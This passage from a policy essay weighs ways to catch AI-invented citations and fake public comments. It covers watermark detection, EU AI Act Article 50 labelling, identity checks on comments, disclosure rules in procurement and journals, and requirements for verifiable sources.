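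Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic has since explained that light proofreading often changes too few words to register, whereas Claude chooses every word of a translation. The detector could therefore flag a person's own letter if Claude translated it, but would miss a chatbot draft that someone had thoroughly reworded.

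Each company has its own key, so the council would need access to several detectors. Anthropic currently gives access to its detector mainly to organizations such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

The published tests mostly concern whether watermarks make writing worse. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and found no significant difference in their ratings. That is good evidence that the watermark does little harm, but it does not show that the watermark helps anyone judge evidence better. The brief could arrive in an unaltered file, with a watermark that correctly identified the model, and still cite "Oduya and Pratley, 2021", a source that does not exist.

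### What Article 50 requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video these systems generate (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). Exceptions include software that only helps with standard editing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market four more months, which ended on December 2 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which has around 190 signatories.

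Organizations and professionals who use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and published AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or public health. People must be able to see the label without special tools. A private citizen who drafts a letter to the council with a chatbot is exempt, because the law does not cover personal, non-professional use. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define published text as text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read. By that definition, a think tank's online report would probably need a label, while a brief that a lobbyist emailed only to officials probably would not.

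A publisher can leave the AI label off if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking and automated review are not enough, and the exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review. Under such a rule, an earlier human review would not have exempted South Africa's draft AI policy from a label if officials had then reworked the text with ChatGPT.

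This exemption is the part of Article 50 most relevant to false citations, but it requires fact-checking only from publishers who want to leave off the label. A publisher who labels a report as AI-generated can meet the duty without checking any of its sources. The rules could still improve evidence if publishers dislike the label enough to check their sources instead. After four months, it is too early to know whether they do.

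### Identity checks on comments

Labels and watermarks would not have stopped the millions of net neutrality comments that people faked without a language model. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended ways to handle mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) mentions reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions, and software that groups duplicates. The recommendation also aims to protect people whose names others have misused. According to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*, ACUS suggested that agencies welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of identical comments. The signers would still be on the record, and staff would have only one text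 to read.

A test for bots might have stopped the crudest abuse. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article based on research for ACUS, reports that on nine occasions more than 75,000 net neutrality comments arrived in the same second. Such a test would be less effective against a campaign whose staff submit messages in other people's names, and current AI agents can probably pass many versions of it.

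An agency could also email each commenter a link and count the comment only after somebody clicks it. This would stop a contractor from using a stranger's real address, but it would prove only that somebody controls the account. About a third of the net neutrality comments came from temporary or disposable email domains, according to the same article. An agency would need something like an official identity document to establish who a commenter is.

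That would discourage some people from commenting. A worker describing safety violations at a factory may not want the employer to find the comment, and an immigrant without legal status may not want to give the government an address. The risk depends largely on what an agency publishes. GAO's *Selected Agencies Should Clearly Communicate Practices Associated with Identity Information*, a review by Congress's audit office, examines whether agencies explain this clearly. The signatories of Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* worried that ACUS's draft might still treat genuine mass comments as a disruption. They considered participation especially important for communities of color because, they said, those communities suffer most from harmful policy changes.

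The researchers who advised ACUS concluded that these comments were not a crisis and knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. But they wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and they interviewed people at only a few agencies. No published study seems to compare how many fakes an identity check stops with how many real people it deters. The case for strict checks looks weaker in federal rulemaking than for a local board that considers how many people take each side, because a sound technical point is just as useful to a federal agency when its author is anonymous.

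### Disclosure of AI use

Newfoundland and Labrador added rules on AI to its standard contracts on December 2, 2025, days after reporters exposed the invented papers in Deloitte's health workforce plan. Suppliers must now disclose any intended use of AI before the government awards a contract, according to Justin Brake's article in The Independent, *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The minister responsible, Barry Petten, said the government may "investigate, approve, deny or modify" that use and may also audit it.

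Disclosure alone would not have exposed the invented papers, because careful and careless firms can both truthfully say they plan to use AI for research. The power to audit is more promising, provided somebody uses it to look up the references. Nobody appears to have compared the province's reports from before and after the change.

Journals have tried disclosure on a much larger scale, and researchers have measured the results. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu 2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these required disclosure. He and Bu estimated statistically how much of the text in abstracts came from AI, and found that the share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. They also searched the full text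 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1 percent, disclosed help from AI. The disclosure rate was rising but had reached only 0.43 percent by early 2025.

These results don't show that the policies had no effect. He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy, so some may have been too recent to influence the papers. They counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. Most of the policies allow authors to use AI for writing, so growth in AI use does not by itself mean authors broke the rules.

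Another figure does suggest that the policies achieved little. Two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals that had a policy. About 70 percent of the journals had one. If those journals also published about 70 percent of all the papers, authors disclosed AI use no more often where a policy existed. This is a weak test because it rests on only 76 papers.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that only one in 40 papers suspected of AI use disclose it. He and Bu got this ratio by dividing the estimated share of AI content by the share of papers with a disclosure, so it is not a count of individual rule-breakers. They suggest that some authors do not understand the rules and that others fear editors will think less of their work. If so, disclosure rules penalize honest authors most. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce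 Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford quotes a critic who wants publishers to drop vague exceptions for "light editing" and to retract papers faster when misuse is clear.

### Certifications and penalties

One safeguard is to have authors certify that they checked their sources. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Other judges issued similar orders. The Fifth Circuit proposed such a rule the same year but decided against it in 2024. A common objection is that lawyers already certify a reasonable inquiry when they sign a federal court filing. In the Minnesota deepfake case, the judge suggested that this inquiry may now include asking expert witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

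Certifications might remind careless lawyers to check their sources but, like the deterrent effect of court sanctions, this is unproven.

Parliaments can similarly ask people who submit evidence to check AI-written drafts and disclose how they used AI. Such guidance costs little and might help people who do not know that chatbots invent sources, but it is hard to enforce. The Australian Senate can treat knowingly false evidence as contempt, but this would not cover someone who unknowingly submitted a chatbot's false claims. Committee staff would still have to check the references. The benefit of such guidance has not yet been demonstrated.

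The Decoder reports that the preprint archive arXiv threatens authors with a one-year ban for submitting unchecked language model output, including invented references. The threat could matter a great deal to researchers who depend on arXiv to circulate their work. But arXiv can punish only what somebody finds, and most invented references get past its moderators. A ban also makes false alarms more harmful, so arXiv should let authors present the cited work before it punishes them.

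Researchers could measure the effect of the ban fairly easily if they repeated Zhao and colleagues' audit and compared the change on arXiv with the change at an archive that has no such penalty. No such comparison seems to have appeared yet.

### Rules about the evidence itself

A consultation could also set requirements for evidence and let people write with any tools they like. For each source, it could require a working identifier, an archived copy, the relevant passage with its page number, and the name of someone who has read the source.

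An identifier such as a DOI lets software find the official record almost instantly. The software must then compare the cited title and authors with that record, because an invented article can carry the DOI of a real one. Many government reports and web pages have no DOI. For these, an archived copy is more useful because it preserves what the author used, even if an agency later edits or deletes the original. Language models gave far fewer dead links when they had a tool to check them, but no one has tested whether requiring a similar check would improve human submissions.

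Quoted passages make it much faster to check whether a source supports a claim. If a page number cut the time per source from an hour to ten minutes, one person could check the sources that organizations cited on the US AI Action Plan in roughly 12 to 29 weeks instead of years. But a quotation can leave out important context, as the one from Jevin West's book did in the Minnesota case, and a language model can invent quotations. The author should therefore supply a copy of the page so that an official can read the surrounding text.

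George argues that governments should require audits of references in the research they commission, much as they require financial audits. She points to publishers' shared screening systems as a model. The Decoder reports that the researchers who conducted the *Lancet* audit want journals to run automatic checks before peer review. Both proposals are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements of its effect on published documents.

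Automatic checks would produce many false alarms, but resolving them would take little time per organization if each checked its own references. Suppose 721 organizations cite 5,000 sources, of which 100 are invented. A checker as good as the best one in the *HALLMARK* test would flag all 100, along with about 180 genuine references. Staff would need about 140 hours to investigate these at half an hour each. If the website instead returned each flagged reference to the organization that cited it and asked for a copy of the source, the work would average about 12 minutes per organization. Authors who have read a real source can usually produce it quickly, and those who relied on a chatbot would discover any invented source before an official did.

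These requirements also have drawbacks. A small charity that read a paper in a library may be unable to share a copy, and an immediate rejection could exclude it from the debate. An agency could accept such a reference provisionally and check it only if it wanted to rely on it. People should also remain free to describe their own experience without citing anything, as when a resident reports three near-misses outside her house.

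Naming a person responsible for each source would address a recurring failure in the exposed cases. If the reference list in South Africa's draft AI policy had named the person who had read each article, at least six entries would have been hard to fill in honestly. But departments could use such a rule to blame junior staff for mistakes caused by a rushed timetable. The named person should therefore have authority to remove a claim when nobody can find its source.

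An agency could test most of these requirements at little cost. In its next consultation, it could ask a random half of the organizations to supply identifiers, quotations and page numbers. It could then compare how many invented and unsupported citations each half submitted, and how many organizations in each half gave up before filing.
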